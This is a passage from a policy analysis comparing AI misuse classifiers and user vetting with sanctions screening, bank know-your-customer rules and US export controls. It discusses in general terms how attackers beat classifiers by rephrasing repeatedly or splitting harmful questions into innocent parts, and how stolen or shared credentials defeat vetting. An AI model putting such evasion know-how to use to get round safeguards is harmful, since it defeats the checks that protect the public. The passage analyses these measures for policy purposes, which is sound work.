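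Even so, OFAC judged the case non-egregious and gave credit for voluntary disclosure. The starting penalty was therefore half of the $1,152,868 that Apple collected from customers for the apps, compared with a legal maximum of $74.3 million. OFAC then reduced it by 19% after weighing the general factors.

Amazon's software had cruder faults. OFAC (2020) reported that the software failed to flag addresses in "Yalta, Krimea", although Crimea was under embargo, Yalta is a city there, and "Krimea" is a common alternative spelling. It also missed orders for Iranian embassies and, several hundred times, the correctly spelled names and addresses of people on the SDN List. The orders were mostly small retail purchases and were worth about $269,000 in total. Amazon disclosed them and paid half that amount, $134,523. The legal maximum was just over $1 billion.

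OFAC had allowed companies to wind down their business in Crimea if they reported the transactions within a set period. Amazon also lost this permission for 362 transactions because it reported them late, even though its screening software had not missed anything. If a future license for an AI model required reports, an accurate classifier wouldn't protect a developer that reported late.

OFAC has criticized other companies' matching methods more directly. *OFAC Lists FAQ 892*, a commentary on one of the agency's notices, quotes OFAC's complaint about "fuzzy logic failures" at the money transfer company MoneyGram. It also says OFAC faulted the payments company Payoneer for "weak algorithms."

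From July 2017, the screening software at Starling, a fast-growing British online bank, compared individual customers only with listed people who were UK citizens or residents. That was 39 of the 3,088 people on the UK list, or about 1.3%. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the bank discovered this in January 2023, when a review found that the system had raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers for seven months. The bank had no formal method for testing or calibrating the software and no record that anyone had done so. A test with one listed name from outside the UK would probably have exposed the problem.

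The FCA fined Starling £28,959,426, although the fine also covered 54,359 accounts that the bank opened for high-risk customers after agreeing to stop. Starling found that at least one sanctioned person had opened an account, and a later review of payments found further possible breaches. The FCA does not enforce the sanctions themselves. It fined Starling for failing to take reasonable care over its systems. This is a program standard, so the FCA would not have needed to prove that any sanctioned person got through.

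Fixing the software also created a lot of work. When Starling screened its 3.5 million customers again, it got about 48,000 alerts. A separate review of almost 4 million past payments produced 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments. The FCA didn't say how many were true matches.

The FCA's review *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (May 2026) gives newer examples from unnamed banks. One bank processed payments for a sanctioned person because its rules for matching spelling and sound were too weak to catch variants of the name. Another bank's filter recognized ships' names only with certain prefixes or formats. A third left a set of transactions unscreened for an extended period because a data feed between two of its systems had failed. Cunningham and colleagues found similar infrastructure bugs in AI safeguards.

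In another of the FCA's cases, the software correctly raised alerts about a newly sanctioned person, but the bank released transactions before anyone restricted the account. Monitoring with a classifier could fail in the same way if reviewers took days to reach the alerts.

### Testing with synthetic names

Most firms can't judge their screening by what it catches. The FCA found that 95% of firms that reported automated or repeat screening in 2024–25 had identified no true match among their customers since 2022. The figure for payments was 98%. A firm with no true matches may have no sanctioned customers or a broken filter, and its ordinary results look the same either way.

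The FCA therefore built its own test. Finextra's *The FCA's new sanctions tool*, written when the regulator announced the plan, put the test data at around 100,000 entities. Firms run this synthetic data through their screening systems, and the FCA checks whether the systems identify the sanctioned parties. The FCA's earlier review, *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023), found that some systems were so sensitive that false alarms strained the staff reviewing them, while others missed names with only minor variations. Some couldn't raise alerts for certain names on the official list, and the firms had no reasonable explanation.

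According to the 2026 review, 90% of the alerts raised during testing correctly identified the sanctioned party when names matched exactly. For names with slight variations, the figure was 75%. Performance improved during the testing.

Read literally, these figures are the shares of alerts that were correct, so they don't measure how many names the software missed. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 sanctioned names through its software and gets 800 alerts, 720 of which point to the right party. Then 90% of the alerts are correct, but the software has found only 72% of the names. The FCA presents the figures as evidence of how well firms identify sanctioned parties, so it may have meant the share of names found. In that case the software missed a tenth of the exact names and a quarter of the variants, and the FCA still called firms "generally effective" on exact matches. Under either reading, the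 review doesn't set a pass mark.

The reasons for the misses are probably more useful to a developer than the percentages. Titles and honorifics lowered some scores below the threshold. Some systems excluded one-word names or names containing digits by default, and some names were too long for the software to process. Several firms had to ask their vendor why the software had missed a name. The FCA criticized firms that relied on a vendor's assurances without doing enough testing of their own. The same criticism would apply to a company that buys access to an AI model and assumes its safeguards work.

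Regulators could test misuse classifiers in a similar way, by sending a secret set of harmful requests through the developer's live system. Anthropic's near-perfect catch rate on its own cybersecurity test compares well with both FCA figures, but Anthropic chose the test examples itself, whereas the FCA's figures come from test data the regulator wrote.

### How far the comparison holds

An outside test works well for sanctions software because the government publishes the names the software should find. Anyone can change a letter in a listed name and know that the software should still find it. A company can also count many of its past misses by running old records through better software, as Starling did with its customers. An AI developer can't get such a count by rerunning old conversations through a better classifier, as the miss rate from Zhang and colleagues showed.

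Not every blocked entity is on the SDN List, however. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, an entity is also blocked if blocked persons together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. If one listed person owns 30% of a company and another owns 25%, the company is blocked even if it isn't on any list. Perfect name matching would miss such a company, so a bank has to find out who owns its customers. The FCA's 2026 review found that some firms struggled when ownership was layered or opaque.

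So sanctions law already makes companies responsible for some facts that their screening software can't detect. This makes it harder for AI developers to argue that a classifier can't be expected to identify who is behind a harmless-looking request. But documents can often establish ownership, while a user's intention to misuse an answer may leave no documentary evidence.

Evaders adapt to sanctions screening, as they do to AI misuse classifiers. Someone incorporated a new company days after OFAC listed SIS, and within two months Apple had helped transfer some of the SIS apps to it. The owner of another company later took over the SIS account and replaced its bank details with his own. Apple did not screen again at either point. The FCA describes customers whose card top-ups came from sanctioned Russian banks through several payment processors that hid the source. This resembles splitting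 a harmful question to an AI into innocent parts, because each step appears ordinary when software checks it alone.

Sanctions evaders, however, adapt much more slowly than people attacking a blocking classifier. Setting up a company or a new payment route takes days or more, and a failed attempt may get the money frozen. Someone attacking a classifier often learns within seconds whether an attempt worked, and can rephrase it hundreds of times. A screening tool that catches 90% of names may therefore keep catching about that share for a while, but a classifier that catches 90% of first attempts could do much worse against someone who keeps trying, unless the developer also limits or bans accounts that repeatedly trigger it.

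### What OFAC says about acceptable miss rates

OFAC doesn't give companies a miss rate that they may rely on, and it won't recommend a match threshold for its own search tool. OFAC (2014) explained that each search has its own facts, so users must choose a threshold based on their own risk assessments and compliance practices. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* adds that using the tool does not limit anyone's civil or criminal liability, so a company could screen with it, miss a listed person and still be liable.

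OFAC's criticism of "weak algorithms" at Payoneer doesn't set a technical standard either. OFAC added a new algorithm to its search tool in January 2021 and kept the two older ones, but this doesn't establish that a company using only the older methods has a weak system.

OFAC came closest to considering a rate in the Apple case, where it counted in Apple's favor that the payments involved were small compared with the company's total annual transactions. But that ratio of violations to all business could be tiny even if the software missed every sanctioned customer, as long as there were few of them. OFAC did not list the same factor for Amazon, which processes billions of transactions a year, and instead cited that scale as a reason to expect better controls.

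OFAC expects effort in proportion to risk. After the Amazon case, it said that global companies relying heavily on automated screening should take "reasonable, risk-based steps" to configure it properly and catch common misspellings. It said only that routine testing "may also be appropriate", whereas New York's Part 504 rule requires the banks it covers to test their systems.

An AI developer that showed OFAC a carefully measured miss rate of 1% would therefore still be liable for any prohibited dealings among the misses. The measurement could help reduce the penalty, mainly as evidence that the developer had tested its system and had a reason for its threshold. It would help less if the same records showed that the developer had known about a weakness for months without fixing it.

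## What do know-your-customer rules require, and can AI developers meet them?

Sanctions law penalizes some mistakes that know-your-customer rules allow. A US bank that accepts a convincing forged passport may still have complied with know-your-customer rules if it followed a sound procedure. AI developers could probably meet the same standard for the customers they vet. OpenAI and Anthropic already do much of what a bank does when it opens an account for those customers, but far less for ordinary accounts. Even a perfect identity check would not show how a customer plans to use the answer.

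### What a bank must do

The main US rule on identifying customers is 31 CFR 1020.220, which eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* reproduces in full. Before opening an account, a bank must obtain the customer's name, address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth. A US person gives a taxpayer number, and anyone else can give the number of a passport or a similar government document.

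The bank then has to verify the customer's identity "to the extent reasonable and practicable". It can inspect a passport or driver's license, or compare the customer's details with a credit bureau's records or a public database. How much it checks depends on its own assessment of the risks. Its procedures must let it form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer really is. The rule doesn't express reasonable belief as a probability or cap the number of impostors a bank may accept.

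The rule is much more exact about procedure. A bank may serve a customer before confirming their identity, as long as it finishes verifying them within a reasonable time after the account opens. Its written program must describe what the customer may do with the account before verification is complete, when the bank will refuse or close an account, and when it will report suspicious activity to the government. The bank must keep the customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes. It must also record how it verified the customer and resolved any substantive discrepancy, and keep those records for five years after making them.

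This standard applies to the identification program as a whole. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many US banks, tells examiners that minor weaknesses and technical violations don't by themselves make a program inadequate (FDIC, 2024).

A borderline classifier score poses a similar problem to customer documents that don't quite match. A developer that followed the bank rule would decide in advance which answers an account with borderline scores can still get, how long a review may take, and when to close the account, but it wouldn't need to prove that every decision was right.

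### Looking behind a company, and keeping watch

Criminals can hide behind companies, so banks also have to find out who owns their business customers. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that writes these rules, describes the duties in *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*. A bank must identify a company's "beneficial owners", meaning every individual who owns 25% or more of it and one individual who controls it.

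A bank could identify everyone the FinCEN rule covers and still deal with a company blocked under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule. If three sanctioned people each own 20% of a company, none of them reaches FinCEN's 25% threshold, but OFAC adds their shares together and treats the company as blocked because they total 60%. FinCEN and the banking agencies warn in their guidance that an adequate identification program doesn't satisfy a bank's separate obligations under OFAC's regulations.

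The due diligence rule also requires banks to understand the "nature and purpose" of a customer relationship, use that understanding to build a risk profile, and watch for suspicious transactions. This is the closest bank KYC comes to examining a customer's intent. A bank that knows its customer is a bakery can notice when the account starts receiving large transfers from abroad. Likewise, an AI developer that knows its customer is a network security firm could notice when someone starts using the account to ask about pathogens.

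Some of these duties became lighter in 2026. Under a FinCEN order of February 13, banks no longer have to verify a company's beneficial owners every time it opens another account. Orrick's *FinCEN grants 'exceptive relief' from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026) lists when they still must: when the company opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on the earlier information, and whenever the bank's own risk-based procedures require it. On November 17, FinCEN proposed adding this relief to the rule itself, with comments due by January 19, 2027, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). Banks must still identify owners, even though the government has eliminated most US beneficial ownership reporting, as Sanneh reported in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (2026).

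WilmerHale welcomes the change because repeatedly collecting the same information annoys customers and achieves little. The new triggers would also suit AI developers, who could recheck a vetted laboratory when its ownership changes or its use of the model no longer matches its stated work, instead of on a fixed schedule.

### From banks to computing

The US government has tried to extend KYC to "infrastructure as a service" providers, which rent out raw computing capacity over the internet. On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US providers to run customer identification programs modeled on those of banks and to verify the identity of foreign persons who open or maintain accounts (Department of Commerce, 2024). Since a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking, it would in practice have had to check something about every customer.

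The proposal also covered foreign resellers of US cloud services, according to the National Law Review, and would have let Commerce restrict access for certain foreign persons or countries. Providers would have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that the reporting duty depended on the same broad definition of knowledge that BIS uses in export control.

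AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed but not enacted. Even if Commerce finalized it, the rule would probably miss most AI misuse, because it is aimed at people who rent computers to train or run their own models, not at someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon.

KYC became a license condition for some chip exports in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China and Macau. BIS previously applied a presumption of denial to these license applications. It now reviews them case by case if the exporter makes a series of certifications.

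Several of these requirements concern remote access, since a prohibited user can rent time on a chip without possessing it. The exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and send it to BIS. It must list any intended remote users who are in one of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is there. It must also confirm, without qualification, that no prohibited party, such as a military intelligence user, will get remote access. The description of the buyer's procedures supports that confirmation.

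BIS calls for "rigorous" KYC but doesn't define the word. It is far stricter about the chips themselves: an independent US laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated. The rule requires no similar test of whether the buyer's KYC procedures would catch a shell company, although BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications. If the government ever made a misuse classifier a license condition, it could require a description of the classifier, as it does for KYC, or an outside test, as it does for the chips. A developer would find it much easier to provide the description than to pass the test.

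In November 2026, BIS went further with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires data centers, foreign chip foundries and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on indirect ownership by persons in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new license requirement for data centers applies only above a threshold of computing power and only where the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. The rule controls access to chips, so it doesn't require AI developers to identify every user of their models.

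### What AI developers check in 2026

Developers check little about the people who open ordinary accounts. Biometric Update reported in 2025 that OpenAI has used Persona, an identity verification company, to screen new sign-ups against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists, with further verification available if needed. Banks do similar screening, but they normally verify the customer's identity first. Without that check, a sanctioned person could easily pass by signing up under an invented name.

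Anthropic asks selected users for a government identity document. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that the requirement covers "a few use cases", which Anthropic had not specified, and that users may be prompted when they access certain capabilities or during routine checks. Anthropic doesn't accept student IDs or employee badges, so the check can establish someone's legal identity but not where they work, which may matter more for a virology question.

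Developers require much more before they release their riskiest capabilities. Anthropic's November announcement describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. Fable is generally available with safeguards in place, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added tiers for people willing to do more to show that they defend computer systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals go through a government ID check and KYC screening. Organizations submit a longer application with identification and a professional use case, and applicants must be willing to answer more questions before and after they get access. OpenAI doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse and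 uses them alongside its other safeguards.

This is close to bank KYC because the developer verifies a document, learns the purpose of the relationship and can ask follow-up questions. To meet the bank standard in full, the developer would also need written procedures for doubtful cases and records that an examiner could follow.

Organizations are harder to vet than individuals because the developer checks the organization, but its employees send the requests. Banking law offers a possible model. One bank may rely on another's identity checks if doing so is reasonable, a federal regulator supervises the other bank, and that bank certifies every year that it runs an anti-money laundering program and performs the checks. A developer could ask a university or security firm to certify every year that it checks the staff who get access, though usually no regulator would supervise those checks.

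### Matching credentials to answers

Vetting is of limited use unless the developer also decides which answers each credential unlocks. Under Wybitul's proposal, experts would help the developer choose the risk categories and the form of verification for each, and most content would stay open to everyone. The paper gives this example for pathogen biology:

| Risk level | Example of content | What the user must show |
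|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | Nothing |
| Moderate | CRISPR (gene-editing) protocols | Proof of identity |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certification |

Suppose a user asks, "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" A vaccine designer needs to know this, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus so that antibodies miss it. The model begins to answer, and a classifier assigns the answer to the high-risk category. The system then checks whether the account has a biosafety certification. If it does, the user gets the answer; otherwise, the system stops and tells the user which certification to provide. A user who has shown only a passport could read about CRISPR protocols but couldn't get this answer.

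When the classification is uncertain, the system could let the model write an answer but log the exchange and review it before the user sees the answer. This resembles the written terms a bank sets for customers it hasn't finished verifying.

The classifier still has to recognize the category, though, and Wybitul notes that nobody has tested classifiers on sorting content by risk in this way. Suppose the classifier recognizes a share r of harmful requests as high-risk, and a share q of the people behind those requests hold the right credential, whether honestly earned, stolen or borrowed. Then

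share of misuse that gets through = (1 − r) + r × q

Suppose the classifier puts 90% of harmful requests in the high-risk category (r), and 10% of those come from users with a credential (q). Then 19 of every 100 harmful requests get through, 10 because the classifier missed them and 9 because the user had a credential. A developer that refused every request in the high-risk category would let through only the 10, but it would also refuse vaccine designers whose questions fell in that category.

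The safety of access controls depends heavily on the quality of the credential. Wybitul argues that for questions a developer already refuses, access controls are a strict improvement, because honest users gain a way in and the developer can make verification strict enough to deter nearly all attackers. Honest users clearly gain, but the safety claim holds only if almost no attackers pass verification. That is plausible if the developer requires a government biosafety certificate, and much less so if it accepts a photo of a driver's license.

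The proposal also includes an untested idea for handling requests the classifier misses. A developer could train a model so that its virology knowledge sits in a separate module, and check the user's credentials whenever that module switches on. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose access to that knowledge.

Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. To get this figure, Wybitul searched the topic labels in a dataset of one million conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans for word fragments such as "genom", "virus" and "immune". The same method gave 2.98% for biology of any kind. The data exclude business customers, who presumably include most professional laboratories. Wybitul also compares the 0.85% with the roughly 0.5% of queries that Anthropic's first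 classifiers wrongly refused. The newer system described by Cunningham and colleagues would refuse 0.05%, which makes the comparison less favorable to verification. But verifying once, through a commercial identity check that the paper prices at less than two dollars, burdens a user less than being refused every time.

### Objections to identity checks

Identity checks link a user's legal name to everything they ask an AI model. A bank can see what its customers buy, but an AI developer may also see their health worries and unpublished research. Wybitul accepts that this creates risks of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and analysis tools that don't expose individual conversations.

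Anthropic has Persona hold users' identity documents and selfies, under a contract that limits what Persona can do with them, so a thief who broke into Anthropic's systems would not find the documents there. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks* reports that Anthropic still decides how long Persona keeps them and can view them when it needs to, for example to handle an appeal.

To protect privacy further, a developer could tell the system that releases answers only whether an account has a biosafety certification. But an investigator who finds serious misuse will want the user's name. A bank-style rule would also require the developer to keep identifying details for years, so some of the loss of privacy comes from the legal standard itself.

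Identity checks also shut out honest people. A skilled researcher may work alone, or live in a country that doesn't issue the certificate a developer wants. Wybitul suggests working with regional authorities and approving such people by hand in the meantime. OpenAI's program has been less flexible. In a thread on its forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user complained that support staff couldn't tell them why verification had failed. OpenAI confirmed that it could not override or explain the result, and that the program did not support retries or appeals. Anthropic says users may get several attempts.

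According to OpenAI's help page on verifying organizations, applicants who fail can keep using its products with their existing access. This limits the harm, but it does little to help an independent security researcher who applied because ordinary access wasn't enough. Banks, by contrast, must have procedures for customers who can't present a photo ID, for instance checking other records or contacting references. A developer that wanted to call its program equivalent to a bank's would need a similar alternative for verifying applicants, and probably some form of appeal.

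Nationality is harder to verify, because bank KYC doesn't establish it. A driver's license can satisfy the identification rule without showing citizenship. US banks have never collected citizenship information, according to *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown* (Sweet, 2026), and a May 2026 executive order on the subject did not explicitly require them to. Regulators have not required it since, according to *Compliance expectations muddied with immigration advisory* (Sanneh, 2026). FinCEN's November proposal would confirm that banks may ask about immigration status where other risk factors justify it. WilmerHale advises banks to be careful about asking, because Congress, state authorities or a later administration may examine their reasons.

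An AI developer could therefore copy a bank's program exactly and still not know its users' nationality, the gap that led to Fable 5's shutdown in June 2026. Critics could object to collecting this information because a passport is weak evidence of intent and sorting by nationality would exclude many honest scientists. The best reply is probably that some national security rules depend on foreign status whether or not it predicts misuse, so a developer subject to one has no choice. But the government can write such rules more narrowly. The January chip rule requires exporters to list remote users based on their location and the headquarters of their company or its parent, so a Chinese citizen working in Boston for an American company would not be listed.

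Finally, verification shows who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. Criminals can steal a vetted account, and an approved user can sell or lend one. In Apple's sanctions case, a blocked developer's account passed to another party without a new check.

Since September 1, 2026, individual members of OpenAI's cyber program have had to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, a login key tied to a physical device, or drop back to standard access, as Biometric Update reported in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A thief who has only the password can't use the program's access. The passkey doesn't stop a member from willingly handing over the device, or an employee from running requests for a paying friend.

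For organizations, OpenAI relies partly on financial liability. A vetted customer must cover the costs of third-party claims if anyone uses its approved credentials in breach of the program's terms, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply. A large security firm will therefore guard its credentials more carefully, but a shell company set up to get access and then disappear has little to lose.

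Bank accounts can also change hands, and the due diligence rule addresses this by requiring banks to keep monitoring them. For an AI developer, continued monitoring means relying on a classifier again. If someone uses a vaccine laboratory's account to request ransomware, the account's credentials will still be valid, and only the content of the requests will show that something has changed.

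## What do export controls require, and is a model's answer an export?

Export controls fit AI misuse better than sanctions or KYC rules in one respect, because they cover dangerous information as well as dangerous people. Before showing someone a technical drawing, an exporter may need to know that person's nationality and plans, whereas a bank can follow its identification rules without learning a customer's nationality and with only a general idea of the customer's plans. But most export controls apply to a model's answer only if it can count as an export of controlled technology, and whether it can is unsettled.

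### From the item to the end use

BIS administers the main US rules for dual-use items, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They cover goods, software and "technology", which is roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. BIS's *Part 732* lists the facts that determine an exporter's obligations, including what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

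A compliance officer first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List. Entry 6A007, for example, covers gravity meters, which BIS controls for reasons of national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list get the label EAR99, and most of them can go to most countries without a license. Companies may classify their own items, but a company that misclassifies an item still needs whatever license the correct classification requires.

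The officer then checks the reasons for control against a chart of countries. An X in the relevant box means the export needs a license unless an exception applies.

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. According to BIS's *Part 734*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or receives the technology in an oral or written exchange. An engineer in Boston can therefore export technology to India by explaining it to an Indian colleague in the same office.

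BIS also restricts exports to particular recipients, many of them on its Entity List. In September 2025 it extended these restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed entities, much like OFAC's 50 Percent Rule. BIS suspended this "Affiliates Rule" that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027. If the rule takes effect again, an exporter that knows a customer has a listed owner will have to determine the size of that owner's stake, and may need a license if it can't.

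The last question is the end use, which can make a license necessary even when the answers to all the earlier questions suggest otherwise. BIS's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* (2012) forbids exporting any item subject to the EAR without a license if the exporter knows that someone will use it for chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. Similar rules cover nuclear weapons and missiles. Lawyers call these rules "catch-all" controls because they apply even to ordinary items that are not on the list. BIS can also tell a company that a particular export needs a license because the risk of such a use is unacceptable, and the company then needs one regardless of what it knew before.

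Related rules restrict what US persons, including companies, may do even when they export nothing. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) explains that Congress directed the president to control US persons' activities connected with weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, wrote in the GPT-4 era that the forbidden "support" is extremely broad and includes any service that may assist a weapons program, even if all the technology involved is foreign or already public.

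Public information is mostly outside the EAR. Technology is "published" when anyone can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for instance from a library, an open conference or a public website. The EAR also exclude results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. One exception is a file that a computer-controlled machine tool can use to make a gun frame, which stays subject to the EAR even after someone posts it online.

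### What counts as knowing

Civil liability for export violations is strict, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. A company that ships a gravity meter without the required license has committed a violation even if it misread the chart in good faith. The catch-all rules, however, apply only if the exporter knew about the end use.

As the first section explains, "an awareness of a high probability" is enough to count as knowledge under 15 CFR 772.1. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, US anti-bribery law has used the same test since 1988, mainly against companies that pay bribes through agents and avoid asking what the agents do with the money.

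In 2004 BIS proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not", which is closer to a number, and offering a safe harbor to exporters who took certain steps. The "high probability" wording is still in force, without the safe harbor.

Companies follow BIS's guidance on "red flags", which are abnormal circumstances suggesting that an export may be headed for the wrong use, user or destination. BIS's examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer who doesn't know what a product does but still wants it, and a customer who offers cash for something expensive that buyers normally finance.

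If there are no red flags, an exporter can generally rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to investigate. If there is a red flag, the exporter must ask about it and then reconsider everything it knows. The sale can go ahead if the explanation is good. If concerns remain, the exporter should drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a license application. An exporter that goes ahead anyway risks a finding that it had "knowledge".

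BIS also tells companies not to "self-blind". They may not cut off information that would reach them in the normal course of business, for example by having salespeople discourage customers from mentioning the end use. Self-blinding doesn't protect a company from liability, and BIS usually treats it as an aggravating factor.

The guidance doesn't clearly require an AI developer to build a misuse classifier, since it covers information that already reaches the company. But a developer that switched off a classifier because it kept raising unwelcome alerts would look a lot like the company in the salespeople example. Deleting conversations to protect customers' privacy is harder to judge, because the developer has a legitimate reason but the deletion still prevents anyone from looking into a red flag.

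### Can a generated answer be controlled technology?

Just Security argues that a model's answer can clearly be an export. The EAR define technology by what the information is for, so it doesn't matter whether an engineer wrote it, someone photocopied it from a blueprint or a model generated it. A detailed design for a missile guidance system is equally dangerous whether it appears in a chat window or a leaked document.

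The article describes tests by the Law Reform Institute, which worked with an expert on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's separate rules for military items. The testers asked public models from four leading US developers plain questions, without jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably fall under ITAR in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct. Correctness may also matter legally, because a design that doesn't work might not contain the information someone needs to produce the item. Newer models presumably give more correct answers.

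Published information is outside the EAR, and models learn largely from public text, so most answers are probably outside it too. An answer that repeats a textbook is, but one that combines scattered facts into a procedure nobody has published may not be. Just Security adds that an answer isn't published merely because a public chatbot produced it, since only one person receives it.

The EAR treat some information as published when anyone can subscribe to it, so a developer might argue that a model's answer qualifies because anyone can buy a subscription and ask the same question. That argument is weaker if a classifier blocks the answer for most people and a vetting program unlocks it for a few, because the answer is then hardly available to everyone without restriction. The developer would have to show that the same information was already public elsewhere.

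One could also argue that nothing was exported because the technology did not exist until the user asked for it, but I expect this argument to fail on the wording of the EAR. The regulations do seem to have been written with existing drawings and files in mind. BIS (2016) last overhauled the relevant definitions to deal with matters such as cloud computing, years before chatbots could produce designs.

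An engineer who works out a new design while replying to a foreign client's email has also sent technology that did not exist before the client asked.

A better argument is that AI developers sell a service. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a November 2026 client alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS said that providing computing capacity over the cloud is not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that opinion in 2014. BIS has also said that letting foreigners use software on a US server is not an export, as long as they can't download the software and don't receive any code, software key or controlled technology.

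That last condition limits the argument's usefulness to a developer. The argument supports the view that a user abroad who chats with a model has not received the model itself. But if the model's answer contains controlled technology, the user has received that technology, and the condition excludes this case.

The First Amendment may be a more serious obstacle. Requiring a license before a model could explain something technical would restrict speech in advance, which US courts rarely allow. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel struck down licensing rules for encryption source code on this ground, although the court later withdrew the opinion. CSET argues that the rules on US persons avoid the problem because they control what people do, not the information they release. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) gives this argument some support, because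 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to designated foreign terrorist groups even though the advice was speech. Both the argument and the decision help the government more when a developer knowingly assists a weapons program than when its model answers an anonymous user's question about sensors.

### Who is the exporter?

The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of items abroad. If a closed model's answer is an export, Just Security concludes that the exporter is most plausibly the company that develops and runs the model, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards apply. The foreign user is only the recipient. Under strict civil liability, a jailbreak would not automatically excuse the developer.

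This argument is fairly convincing when one company both controls the classifier and chooses the customers. It is less clear when a US software firm builds a product on another company's model and sells it abroad. The software firm then chooses the customers while the developer controls the classifier, and each could say that the other determined what left the country. The case is simpler when an American user gets an answer in the United States and emails it to a foreign supplier, because the user sends it abroad.

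Developers can also export to their own staff. Foreign employees may use internal models that lack the safeguards of the public versions, so a model's answer to one of them could be a deemed export. Just Security recommends Technology Control Plans, which universities and defense contractors already use. These plans combine logs, staff screening, training and regular audits.

No comparable plan exists for the public. Just Security argues that developers can't reliably classify each answer as the model writes it, block every controlled subject without ruining the product, or ignore the rules without risking liability. It therefore recommends that the government hold safeguards to a higher standard for the most sensitive technologies and stop requiring zero failures elsewhere.

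BIS has accepted imperfect automated checks before. Under its rules for encryption software, putting certain code online where foreigners can download it is an export unless the provider takes "precautions adequate to prevent unauthorized transfer". For some products, these precautions include software that checks foreign computers' addresses for government endings such as ".mil". The provider must also warn recipients about export controls and have them confirm that the software is not for a government user.

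A foreign official with a home internet connection could get past the check by lying. BIS still wrote it into the encryption rule, so a provider doesn't have to show that it catches every official. BIS could accept a similar check for AI answers, but it would have to write a new rule first, because the encryption rule doesn't cover them.

### The same answer, seven recipients

Suppose a model running in the United States produces unpublished technology for making a sensor. Suppose also that this technology needs a license for China but not for Germany or Canada, that no license exception applies, and that nothing suggests a forbidden end use. If the answer counts as technology subject to the EAR, whether sharing it requires a license depends entirely on who receives it.

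| Recipient | Is it an export? | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Chicago | No | No |
| Chinese citizen in Chicago with a green card | No | No |
| Chinese citizen in Chicago on a student visa | Deemed export to China | Yes |
| Canadian citizen in Chicago on a work visa | Deemed export to Canada | No |
| German citizen in Berlin | Export to Germany | No |
| US citizen visiting Shanghai | Export to China | Yes |
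| Chinese citizen in Shanghai | Export to China | Yes |

The green card matters because permanent residents count as US persons and may receive technology that foreign persons may not, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains. The American in Shanghai needs a license because sending technology out of the country is an export regardless of the recipient's nationality.

A classifier that reads only the text would give all seven answers the same score, so any threshold would either block the four lawful answers or release the three unlawful ones. A user's internet address would help establish location unless the user disguises it, but it can't distinguish the student from the green-card holder.

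The end use could change some of these results. If the developer knew that the German user was working on a chemical weapon, the answer would need a license, even though it normally wouldn't for a user in Germany. But CSET notes that export controls don't cover activity that takes place entirely within the United States and involves no foreign persons. An American in Chicago who wants to attack the city would fall under other laws. Export controls can therefore forbid an answer to a harmless student but not cover an answer to one of the users a misuse classifier most needs to stop.

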